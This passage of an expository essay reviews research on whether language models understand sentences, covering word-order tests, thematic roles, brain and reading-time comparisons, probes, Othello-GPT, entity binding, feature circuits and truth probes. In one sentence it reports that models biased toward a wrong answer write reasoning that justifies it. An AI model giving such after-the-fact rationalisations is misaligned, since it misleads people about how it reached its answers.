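Some answers should have changed, though, because many of the swaps (but not all) change a question's meaning. For example, swapping two nouns turned "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" Pairs of unrelated questions stay unrelated after a swap, so the models could get those right without using word order. But even if they got all of those right, an overall figure of 86.9% means that they still matched at least 74% of the true duplicates after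 the swap. Extra training that made a model more sensitive to word order also improved its results on most of the tasks, which suggests that ignoring word order had hurt its performance.

Pham and colleagues assume that a system that truly understood language would reject a shuffled sentence, or guess. People don't always do either. Readers are known to sometimes accept sentences like "I met my friend kind at the station" as grammatical. Kondo and Yano (2026), in *Readers can recognise multiple words at a glance but out of order*, found this effect even when they showed Japanese readers all the words at once, too briefly to read them one by one. People also repair what they read. *Lexical semantic content, not syntactic structure, is the main contributor* gives the example "The mother gave the candle the daughter", which most people take to mean that the daughter got the candle. A charitable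 reader might repair the question about lung marijuana in the same way. A fairer test would use sentences that make equally good sense in both orders.

### Working out the order from the words

Whitammer and colleagues, who found that the words of an English sentence can rarely form another sentence with a substantially different meaning, also tested whether a program could put scrambled words back in order. Their program starts with a random order, cuts it into a few pieces, rearranges the pieces, and keeps the result if GPT-2 gives it a higher probability. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. Whitammer and colleagues then gave fine-tuned BERT models the same test sentences in the original order, in random order and in the order that the program had inferred. These are some of the percentages of right answers:

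| | Original | Random | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| Does this passage answer the question? | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 |
| Does this passage entail this sentence? | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 |

The models did worse when the words were in random order, so they hadn't ignored order altogether. Putting the words in the inferred order recovered about half of the loss on film reviews, almost three quarters on questions and all of it on entailment. Most of the information the models needed was therefore in the bag of words, at least for a program that knows what English sentences usually look like.

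Next-word prediction gave a similar result. Whitammer and colleagues hid from GPT-2 the order of the last seven words before a gap, leaving the earlier text intact. Seven words can be arranged in 5,040 orders, and the true order was the most probable 83% of the time.

The method restores the most likely sentence, so it can make mistakes when roles are easy to swap. In a sentence from Wikipedia, an essay by Mao Zedong furthers a thesis of Marx and Lenin. The program rearranged it so that an essay by Marx and Lenin furthered a thesis of Mao's, although Marx and Lenin had both died before Mao wrote the essay. Given the words of "the man bit the dog", it would presumably produce "the dog bit the man". These results are also limited to English. In Russian, word endings show who does what, so speakers can often reorder a sentence without changing those roles.

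### Training on shuffled text

In 2021 Koustuv Sinha and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, on books and Wikipedia articles after shuffling the words within each sentence. After fine-tuning on ordinary text, the model scored only slightly worse on GLUE than one pretrained normally. Word order seemed to contribute little to what the model learned in pretraining.

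Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found some information about word order in these models. They trained a probe to decide which of two words came earlier in a normal sentence, using only the model's vectors for the words. The probe was right about 81% of the time for the normal model and 65% to 72% of the time for the shuffled one. For a third model, which had no position information, it did little better than guessing.

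The shuffled text still contained some information about word order. Sinha's team had shuffled whole words before the software split them into pieces. If "unhappily" becomes "un", "happi" and "ly", for example, the pieces stay together in the right order, so the model can learn that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance. Even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the pieces themselves, small models learned a little about position, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

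The choice of tests had also hidden the damage. On GLUE without its grammar task, the shuffled model scored on average only 3.3 points below the normal one, but on a group of harder tests the gap was 8.1 points. In one of these tests, the model has to work out who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." The names are equally plausible, so a reader has to notice that Sid did the explaining. Fine-tuning on normal sentences had not fully taught the shuffled model to do this.

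The sceptical reading of the 2021 result was therefore partly right about GLUE, which often doesn't require word order, but the result didn't show that models can't use order or don't need it. BERT and RoBERTa are also small models from 2018 and 2019, and fine-tuning one for a single task tends to make it rely on whatever cue works for that task. A chatbot has to handle thousands of tasks, and order matters in many of them. In a program, for instance, swapping the two numbers in a subtraction usually gives the wrong result.

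### Matching captions to pictures

Models that connect text with images had the same weakness more obviously. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns a picture into one vector and a caption into another, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs together. In 2022 Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed that CLIP and similar models often couldn't choose correctly between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". During training, such a model has to pick the right caption from a batch of mostly unrelated ones, and detecting a horse and some grass is usually enough to do that. Adding captions with swapped words to the training data helped considerably. But in 2023 Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues pointed out that many of the wrong captions in such tests, like the one about grass eating a horse, were so implausible that a program could reject them without using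 the picture. With more plausible wrong captions, the improvements were smaller. Chatbots that accept pictures generally pass many vectors for parts of the picture to a language model along with the text. They can therefore relate individual words to parts of the picture, although some still use a network like CLIP to produce those vectors.

### Who saved whom

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, studied thematic roles, the parts that people and things play in an event. They focused on the agent, who acts, and the patient, who is acted on. Their sentences described events that are equally plausible with the roles swapped, such as a lawyer saving an author, so that plausibility would not reveal who did what. They tested four models that had only been pretrained: BERT, the smallest GPT-2, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and Persimmon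 with 8 billion.

In the first experiment, each of 94 sentences had several variants. For "the lawyer saved the author", one variant was the passive "the author was saved by the lawyer", which describes the same event. Another was "the author saved the lawyer", which looks more like the original but describes the opposite event. Denning and colleagues compared the vectors that the models computed for whole sentences. In all four models, the reversed sentence was closer to the original than the passive was. But 117 people who rated how similar such sentences were judged the passive to be more similar to the original.

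The vectors may still have contained the information. The measure of similarity covers all the numbers in a vector, and these also reflect the sentence's grammar and words. Similarly, two addresses that differ only in the house number look almost the same, but the postman needs that number to deliver a letter.

A second experiment therefore tested whether role information was present anywhere in the models. It used 1,200 sentences about giving, in twelve constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man." A classifier took the difference between two sentences' vectors and predicted whether the same person was the giver in both. It was trained on ten constructions and tested on the other two, so it couldn't rely on cues such as the word "by". Its accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its best result, about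 63%, came from one layer of GPT-2 and varied widely between constructions.

BERT's attention was much more informative. A classifier using the weights of a single attention head was right 79% of the time. In this head, the verb's attention weight was higher for the giver than for the receiver in most of the constructions, wherever the giver appeared in the sentence. About 70% of people rated the sentences with matching roles as more similar. BERT had evidently learned to pick out the giver, although this affected its vectors only weakly.

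The classifier may have missed some of the information in the vectors. Suppose one number in a vector is +1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman does. Subtracting one sentence's value from the other's gives 0 when the roles match, and either +2 or −2 when they don't. Denning and colleagues used a linear classifier, which can't separate 0 from both +2 and −2 with a single cut-off, unless the pairs happen to be ordered so that every mismatch gives the same sign. But the same kind of classifier succeeded with the attention weights, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

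Denning and colleagues left out models with later training because they wanted to know what a model can learn from word prediction alone. They also didn't ask the models any questions, since a wrong answer might only mean that a model had misunderstood the question. Their results therefore don't show how often a chatbot mixes up the lawyer and the author. They tested attention heads only in BERT, and left open whether the role information in those heads affects what a model predicts.

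### Comparing models with brains

Some researchers have looked for evidence of understanding in similarities between models and brains. Dolan (2026) reports in *Human brains track who did what to whom* that a 2021 study found transformers' vectors could predict nearly all of the predictable part of the brain's response to sentences. A 2024 reanalysis traced much of this success to how the original researchers had split their data, and to simple regularities such as each brain measurement resembling the one before it. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* attributes most of the match to the meanings of individual words and little to word order.

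Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported a different kind of similarity, described in HealthDay's *Study finds human language processing mirrors how AI understands words*. As people listened to a 30-minute podcast, their brain signals for each word developed in the same sequence as the layers of a language model. But in ordinary speech, sentences with different meanings nearly always contain different words too, so the match doesn't show whether the model and the brain treat word order alike.

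Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, separated the two. They wrote 108 sentences in six groups of 18, and the sentences in each group shared most of their words. One group included "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read every sentence in a brain scanner, usually four times. The final version of the paper appeared in October 2026 as *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*.

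For every pair of sentences, Fodor and colleagues measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were. They did the same with each model's representations and calculated the correlation between the two sets of similarities. A separate group of 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning. The 918 pairs from within the same group matter most, because their words barely differ. These are the correlations for those pairs, with brain activity taken from regions that process language:

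| | Brain activity | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (mean of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of concepts and relations | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word vectors sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The word average ignores order and did worst on both measures. The transformers did better, but they gave sentences with exchanged roles higher similarity scores than people did. The best match came from a simple system that computes a separate vector for each role, such as agent or patient, and compares sentences role by role. Fodor and colleagues conclude that the brain represents roles more prominently than transformers do.

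All the correlations with the brain are small, partly because brain scans are noisy. The graph system also matched the visual cortex better than the language regions, so some of its success may reflect how the sentences looked on the screen. Two of the five transformers, ERNIE 2.0 and SentBERT, date from 2019, but Llama 3, a larger model from 2024, did no better in most of its layers.

Most surprisingly, people's own ratings of the sentences had a correlation of almost zero with the brain activity. The raters were not the people in the scanner, and they compared sentences directly, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. Still, a poor match with the scans doesn't show a lack of understanding, because the raters were 502 English speakers who could understand sentences like "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director".

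Fodor and colleagues don't draw that conclusion about models either. Reviewers of the first version of *When word order matters* objected that a transformer might encode sentence structure in a form this kind of comparison doesn't detect. The researchers replied that they had never denied this, and that their claim was about how similar the model's representations are to the brain's.

Their own study contains good evidence that a language model can identify roles. GPT-4's similarity ratings for the same sentence pairs had a correlation of 0.838 with people's ratings, higher than any system in the table. GPT-4 had also labelled the agents and patients for the system that matched the brain best. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and neither this study nor Denning's tested a frontier model from 2025 or 2026.

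A difference between models and brains matters for explaining how people process language, but much less for whether a model understands. Like Block's Martians, a model could work differently from us, for instance by representing roles in a few attention heads and using them whenever a question needed them. Someone who thinks understanding requires a particular kind of inner representation would have to explain why it must be the kind brains have.

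### Where readers go back

Eye movements show in more detail how people work out the structure of a sentence. Most people who read "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion" first assume that the hiker found a dog. At "was", they realize that the hiker found something out about the dog. Sentences that mislead readers in this way are called garden-path sentences. Adding "that" after "found" prevents this misreading.

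According to one theory, a word's difficulty depends only on how unexpected it is. Surprisal, the penalty from pretraining expressed in bits, measures how unexpected a word is. A word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If the theory is right, a language model's probabilities should predict how much longer people take to read "was".

Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, tested this with recordings from 368 readers and 409 sets of estimates from language models. They first measured how reading times rose with surprisal in ordinary sentences from news and novels, and then used that relation to predict what would happen in the difficult ones. The table shows how much the misleading beginning affected reading at the word that reveals the mistake, averaged over three kinds of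 garden-path sentence:

| | Readers | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the word, when the reader then moves on | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often readers jump back from it | 92% | 8% |
| Extra time before getting past it, after jumping back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

At the following word, the extra time after jumping back was 584 milliseconds, 20 times the highest prediction. The models therefore predicted the slowdown well when readers kept going, but predicted almost none of the extra time spent rereading.

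A steeper relation between surprisal and reading time wouldn't solve the problem, because any formula based on surprisal alone must predict the same time for words with the same surprisal. Timkey and colleagues compared words to which GPT-2 gave the same surprisal, between 12 and 15 bits. Readers who went back to earlier words took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past the next word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds in garden-path sentences.

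Larger models with more training data predicted smaller effects and so matched people less well. The largest model the paper names has 12 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models, but the trend gives no reason to expect that greater size would help. Building grammatical structure or a limited memory into the models didn't help much either. However, *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that surprisal from some neural models can account for these effects.

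Timkey and colleagues suggest that readers go back when they have to rebuild the structure of the sentence, and that this takes effort beyond that caused by surprise alone. The study measured the models' predictions, not their interpretations, so a model might still interpret the hiker's discovery correctly without anything like looking back, as some people do.

Memory may explain part of the difference. Crabbé (2026), in *STRUCTURALCOST*, measured the reading times of 475 people on sentences that varied in the distance between the subject and the main verb. People slowed down at the verb as the distance grew, especially when other clauses came between. Language models of several designs and sizes showed some of this pattern but underestimated the slowdown, which Crabbé attributes to the limits of human working memory. A transformer can still draw directly on the subject when it reaches the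 verb, so being less affected by distance is hardly a sign that it understands the sentence less well.

A good match with human readers wouldn't show understanding either. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that models that use only the last few words best predict how long people spend on each word in ordinary reading. If so, it is because much of that time depends on how predictable the word is from its neighbours, and a system can capture that without working out who did what to whom.

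## What is found inside the models

Researchers can study what a language model works out from a sentence by recording every number it computes and changing any of them while it runs. This is more direct than comparing the model with human readers, which reveals little about what the model works out. But the numbers have no labels, so even if a vector with thousands of entries records who bit whom, researchers still have to find where in the vector that information is.

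### Carrying information and using it

Suppose a model is given "The keys to the cabinet" and assigns "are" a higher probability than "is". It may have detected that the subject is plural, or it may rely on a cruder cue, such as how often "are" turns up soon after "The keys". Millière and Buckner describe two conditions a state inside the model must meet to count as representing the subject as plural. The state must reliably carry the information that the subject is plural, and the model must use that information to choose the verb.

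Researchers check the information condition with a probe. They run the model on many sentences whose subjects they have labelled singular or plural, record the vector at one layer just before the verb, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from it. The most common kind is the linear probe, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain in detail. It computes

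score = w · x + b

where x is the model's vector, and the weights w and the constant b come from the labelled examples. A positive score means plural and a negative one singular. In a toy case with two entries, the vector might be (3, 1) after "The keys to the cabinet" and (1, 3) after "The key to the cabinets". With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the scores are 2 and −2. If the probe also gets new sentences right, the vectors carry the information.

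A vector can contain information that has no effect on the model's output. Researchers therefore also use interventions, which are deliberate changes to a model's internal activity, to see whether its output changes accordingly. In the toy case, changing (3, 1) to (2, 2) brings the score to 0, which erases the information about number, but keeps the sum of the entries at 4 in case the sum affects something else. If the model then loses its preference for "are", it was using the erased information. In 2022 Karim Lasri and colleagues erased number information from a real model in roughly this way, and its verbs agreed with their subjects less often.

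Interventions can also help explain mistakes. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the probe reads "plural" from its vector, and changing the vector to "singular" makes the model write "is", the model probably chose the wrong verb because it misrepresented the subject. Millière and Buckner add that this reasoning requires a theory of what the state is for. Without one, there is no basis for calling "plural" an error, just as there is none for calling the frog's snap at a bee an error.

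There is good evidence that language models represent grammar in this sense. But grammatical number is a fact about language, and a model that tracks it may represent nothing about keys. The dispute is mostly about world models, which are internal representations that mirror the structure of some part of the world and guide the system's output. Chen and colleagues note that some people who hold a model-based account of understanding treat finding a world model as finding understanding itself. World models are easiest to check for in board games, where researchers know the exact state at every moment.

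### A board that the model never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times after a player places it, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

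Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal Othello moves, each written as a list of squares such as "E3, D3, C5". Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square that is empty at the start. It was given no rules, no picture of the board and no information that C4 is next to C5. In games it had not seen, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model can't have been repeating games from memory.

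Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, only slightly less often than probes trained on an untrained network. A more complex probe with two layers cut the error to 1.7%. This left room for doubt, because a complex probe might partly reconstruct the board itself.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by using linear probes to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, rather than black from white. The probes were up to 99.6% accurate. The linear probes for colour had failed because the players alternate. A state that means "mine" stands for black on one turn and white on the next, so no fixed set of weights can translate it into a colour. The model's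 format also suits the rules, which depend only on which discs belong to which player. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracy with the same kind of probe.

Both teams then changed the board inside the model and left the list of moves alone. Li and colleagues adjusted the model's vectors until the probe reported that one disc had changed colour. Nanda and colleagues simply added the vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer. If a position has ten legal moves, the ten moves that the model ranks highest should be those ten. The table counts the wrong and missing moves per position, judged by the rules for the altered board:

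| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Disc recoloured, possible position (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Disc recoloured, impossible position (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Disc recoloured by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Disc erased by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The impossible positions are the most persuasive evidence because no legal game leads to them, so the model can't have learned from its training games which moves tend to follow. Othello-GPT therefore meets both conditions, since its vectors encode the state of the board and its moves depend on that state.

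In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they all learned similar features of the board. Beckmann and Queloz report that the layout of the board seems to be represented too. When they flattened the probes' directions into two dimensions, neighbouring squares appeared next to each other in a rough grid. This evidence is weaker, because Li and colleagues had seen a grid, though a more jumbled one, even in an untrained network, and nobody has shown that the model uses the layout.

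### Rules of thumb and impossible streets

Othello-GPT apparently has more than one way of finding legal moves. If it always worked out the board first and derived the moves from it, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game the order was often reversed, and increasingly so towards the end. By then, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler cue may be enough. The model still used the board in late positions, since changing its internal representation of the board changed the predicted moves correctly.

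Later, more detailed analysis of the Othello model found what Millière and Buckner call a "bag of heuristics". One rule, for example, updates particular squares only when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network track the stage of the game and favour edge squares late on. A person who knows Othello applies one rule about trapped lines everywhere on the board, whereas the model has many local rules that sometimes conflict.

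This finding is about how the model computes the board, and doesn't weaken the evidence that it represents the board. Local rules that together get 99% of squares right still produce a representation that the model uses. But they give less reason to expect the representation to stay accurate in unusual cases.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a high rate of legal moves can be misleading. Its example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random keeps no record of the board, yet its move is valid in more than 99% of possible positions because hardly any of them contain a full column.

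They proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should find the continuations that are possible after one but not the other, even when these are many moves long. The random Connect-4 program finds none of these distinguishing continuations.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. The models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly all their turns were possible, they usually found the shortest route, and their internal states seemed to encode where the taxi was. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' directions, it contained streets at impossible angles and flyovers across other streets. The models also failed when the researchers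 added detours. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa describes getting one map of Manhattan after a right turn and a completely different one after a left turn.

Many people who find their way around a city well would draw a poor map of it, so the strange streets alone prove little. The failure with detours is more serious, because residents can usually find another route when a street is closed. The experiment shows that correct directions, and even a successful probe for location, don't guarantee a coherent map.

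What a model learns also depends on its training examples. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reports that only one of the models passed the stricter tests for Othello, and that training on random moves gave better results than training on expert games. Random players make bad moves that experts avoid, so their games cover more of what can happen. Text on the internet describes everyday events in many different ways, but we can't tell from small transformers trained on taxi routes whether that is enough.

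Whether Othello-GPT has a world model depends on how much we require of one. It has a representation that mirrors the board and guides its moves. If a world model also needs a consistent set of rules, Othello-GPT probably doesn't qualify, because it has a patchwork of local rules. A still stricter definition requires the system to use the representation to try out possible futures, and Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT does this.

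### Keeping Alice's country apart from Bob's

Models trained on ordinary text are harder to study because no one can write down the complete state of the world the text describes. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) therefore used very short texts, such as one that puts Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer where Bob lives, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand. A bag of words would register all four names but not which person belongs with which country.

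They proposed that the model attaches a tag to each person and each country, and that Bob and Thailand get matching tags. To answer a question about Bob, it finds the country whose tag matches his. In the simplest version, the tag is a vector that the model adds to the representation of the word:

vector for a country in pair k = vector for the country + tag for pair k

This makes it possible to isolate the tags. Over many texts with different countries, Feng and Steinhardt took the average vector for the country in the second pair and subtracted the average for the country in the first. The countries themselves cancel out and leave the difference between the tags. Adding this difference to the vector for France and subtracting it from the vector for Thailand should swap their tags, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. These are the percentages of answers that matched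 the original text, for a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters:

| | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 99 | 100 |
| Countries' tags swapped | 0 | 3 |
| People's tags swapped | 0 | 1 |
| Both swapped | 97 | 99 |
| Random vectors in place of both tags' differences | 97 | 100 |

"How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?" found that models can link two things in a text, such as a person and the country they live in, by adding matching tags to their internal representations. When the tags of two people were swapped, the model gave each person the other's country. Swapping the countries' tags as well restored the right answers, because the pairs matched again. Random vectors had almost no effect, so the switched answers weren't just a result of disturbing the model. Every sufficiently large model tested in the Pythia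 and LLaMA families used such tags, and tags from one task worked in others. The mechanism isn't universal, though, since in one question-answering task the model connected the pairs in a different way.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) traced the tags to a part of the vectors that encodes the order in which the text introduces things, so Bob's tag amounts to "second". This works with two people, but Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that it works less well with longer lists in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

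They used pairs of texts like these:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

Researchers took the model's vector at the end of the question about Ann, just before the model looks up the answer, and inserted it at the same point in the text about Tim. The model should now answer "jam" if the vector means "the second pair", "ale" if it means "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it points directly to the pie.

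The models used all three mechanisms. In lists of 20 groups, each linking three things instead of two, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, the position signal blurred into neighbouring positions and accounted for only about 20% of answers, while the other two mechanisms contributed more. A formula that combined all three predicted the models' probabilities with 95% agreement. People also remember the ends of a list better than the middle, though that doesn't mean people and models use the same mechanisms.

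This is much clearer evidence than the faint traces of thematic roles that Denning and colleagues found in models' vectors, mainly because the interventions change the answers predictably. It shows that ordinary language models keep track of which facts in a text belong together. But the texts are very simple and state every connection outright, whereas in Nora's story the reader has to infer that the dog ate the cake.

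### From Dallas to Austin

To trace an inference, researchers must find the concepts involved. A single entry in a vector seldom corresponds to one concept, because models store more concepts than their vectors have entries. Each concept has its own direction, and the directions overlap slightly. This causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are active at once. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few items from a very long list. They call these items features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most.

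In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

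In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replaced its neurons, and used the copy to diagram which features led to a given answer. Because the copy is imperfect, they tested each diagram by intervening in the original model.

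One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The diagram showed the two-step route, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, while suppressing the features for saying a capital made it produce something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

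The California result is especially good evidence of two-step inference because the prompt still said Dallas, and a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not produce Sacramento. But Lindsey and colleagues also found such a link working alongside the two-step inference.

Researchers found that a model planned its rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. If it chose each word without looking ahead, it would start to choose a rhyme only at the end of that line. Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating one for "green" changed the likely last word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break and not at later words.

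The model still produces one word at a time, but it can first plan where the text will end up. *What's the plan?* (2026) compared several language models and found planning circuits that resemble those in Haiku. It also cites an older sign of planning. When researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes reasoning that justifies that answer, so the answer must have influenced the model before it wrote the reasoning.

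Lindsey and colleagues report that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes that capture only a small part of what the model does. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model didn't plan or their tools missed the relevant features. Their results therefore establish that a model trained on ordinary text makes inferences and plans ahead, but not how often.

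### Probes for truth

Several research groups trained probes on true and false sentences and reported that the probes could tell from a model's vectors which sentences were true. When the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes on negations of the same sentences, the probes did worse than guessing, according to Millière and Buckner.

The probes did worse than guessing, which is a clue to what they had learned. Suppose a probe detects whether the words in a sentence are familiar together. It will correctly label "Paris is the capital of France" true and "Rome is the capital of France" false. But it will also label "Paris is not the capital of France" true, because the words still go together, and it will get nearly every negated sentence wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann similarly suggest that the probes had found something that merely accompanies truth in simple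 positive sentences.

The failure is evidence against these probes rather than against the models, which may represent truth in some other form or use different states for different subjects. But it shows why high accuracy on one kind of sentence is not enough. In related work, Levinstein and Herrmann set four standards for calling a state a belief. It should track the truth, fit logically with the model's other states, be readable in the same way across subjects, and affect what the model produces. A probe that labels both a sentence and its negation true fails the second standard, and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that no existing method met all four. For most of the questions in this field, researchers can more easily show that a model represents what a text describes than that it represents whether the text is true.

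### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to divide understanding into three levels, each a way of grasping connections. Conceptual understanding connects the many ways one thing can appear, as the bridge feature does. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and keeps track of facts that change. Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule that explains them all.

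The evidence for the conceptual level is strong. Another feature, for eyes, responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws an eye. These have no surface form in common, so the model must have connected them by what they depict. Interventions like the one with California give the best evidence that such features matter in normal operation. Forcing a feature to ten times its usual maximum shows only what it can do in extreme conditions. The networks that extract features also sometimes merge or split concepts, or pick up statistical accidents, and researchers still dispute how well the extracted features match what the model uses.

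The evidence for the state-of-the-world level is more mixed. Many stored facts look like simple associations. When Claude 3.5 completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raised the probability of every sport, and the name raised the probability of basketball in particular. Philosophers usually contrast this kind of isolated factual knowledge with understanding. The route from Dallas through Texas to Austin is better evidence because it joins two facts to reach a third. Othello-GPT is the clearest case of a model representing a changing situation, but it is a small model of a closed game, and Beckmann and Queloz themselves compare it to a fruit fly in a laboratory.

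Their main example of principled understanding is a tiny transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. The sum of 55 and 71 is 126, which is 13 more than a full turn, so the answer is 13. The model first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

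The researchers worked out how. The model turned each number into an angle on a circle and added the angles, using the school formula

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

and its counterpart for the sine. Going round the circle takes care of the full turns automatically. In simplified form, the score that it gave to each candidate answer c for the sum of a and b was

score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113) over five values of k

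where k is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around a circle. For 55 + 71 and the right answer, 13, the part in brackets is 113, so every cosine is 1. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 gets 0.998, which is almost as good. With k = 40, say, it gets only −0.61. Combining several circles therefore singles out the right answer.

The researchers also switched off parts of the network at different stages of training and found that this method had been developing while the model still seemed to be memorising. A training penalty for large parameters later cleared away the memorised sums, because the general method could work with smaller ones. The model had in effect turned from LOOK-UP into EQUATION by finding a short rule that covered cases it had never seen, much as Wilkenfeld's account of understanding as compression requires. The target is very narrow, though, since the model had learned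 how 113 symbols combine but nothing that would connect them with five apples or a bus timetable.

Large models trained on ordinary text also contain general methods, but they combine them with rougher ones. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used one pathway that estimated the sum at around 92, another that determined its last two digits, 95, and a third that determined its last digit, 5. Together they gave the right answer. In a 2025 study, Wes Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line by representing the number of characters so far and the line length as positions on a curve, and rotating one to compare it with the other. The model learned this general method for a real task from text, but the method was fixed when training ended, so it doesn't show that a model can discover a new principle while working on a new problem. Beckmann and Queloz call that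 ability fluid understanding, as opposed to crystallised understanding.

They conclude that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised passages to general rules, working in parallel with little central control. In a 2025 experiment that supports this, Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that mattered only for particular inputs. The model largely lost its ability to recite passages and answer factual questions from memory, but mostly kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given.

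The mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of arguments such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". When the content is absurd, as in "all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions", other parts of the model can override the circuit, and the model may reject a valid argument. People make similar mistakes and also rely on shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can notice a shortcut and override it in favour of a simpler, more general explanation. That is true of careful people with time to think, but less obviously true of most people most of the time. Their practical point is stronger, that a correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model used a general rule or a rule of thumb, and the two will give different answers on cases unlike those in training.

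## Common sense and the benchmarks built to test it

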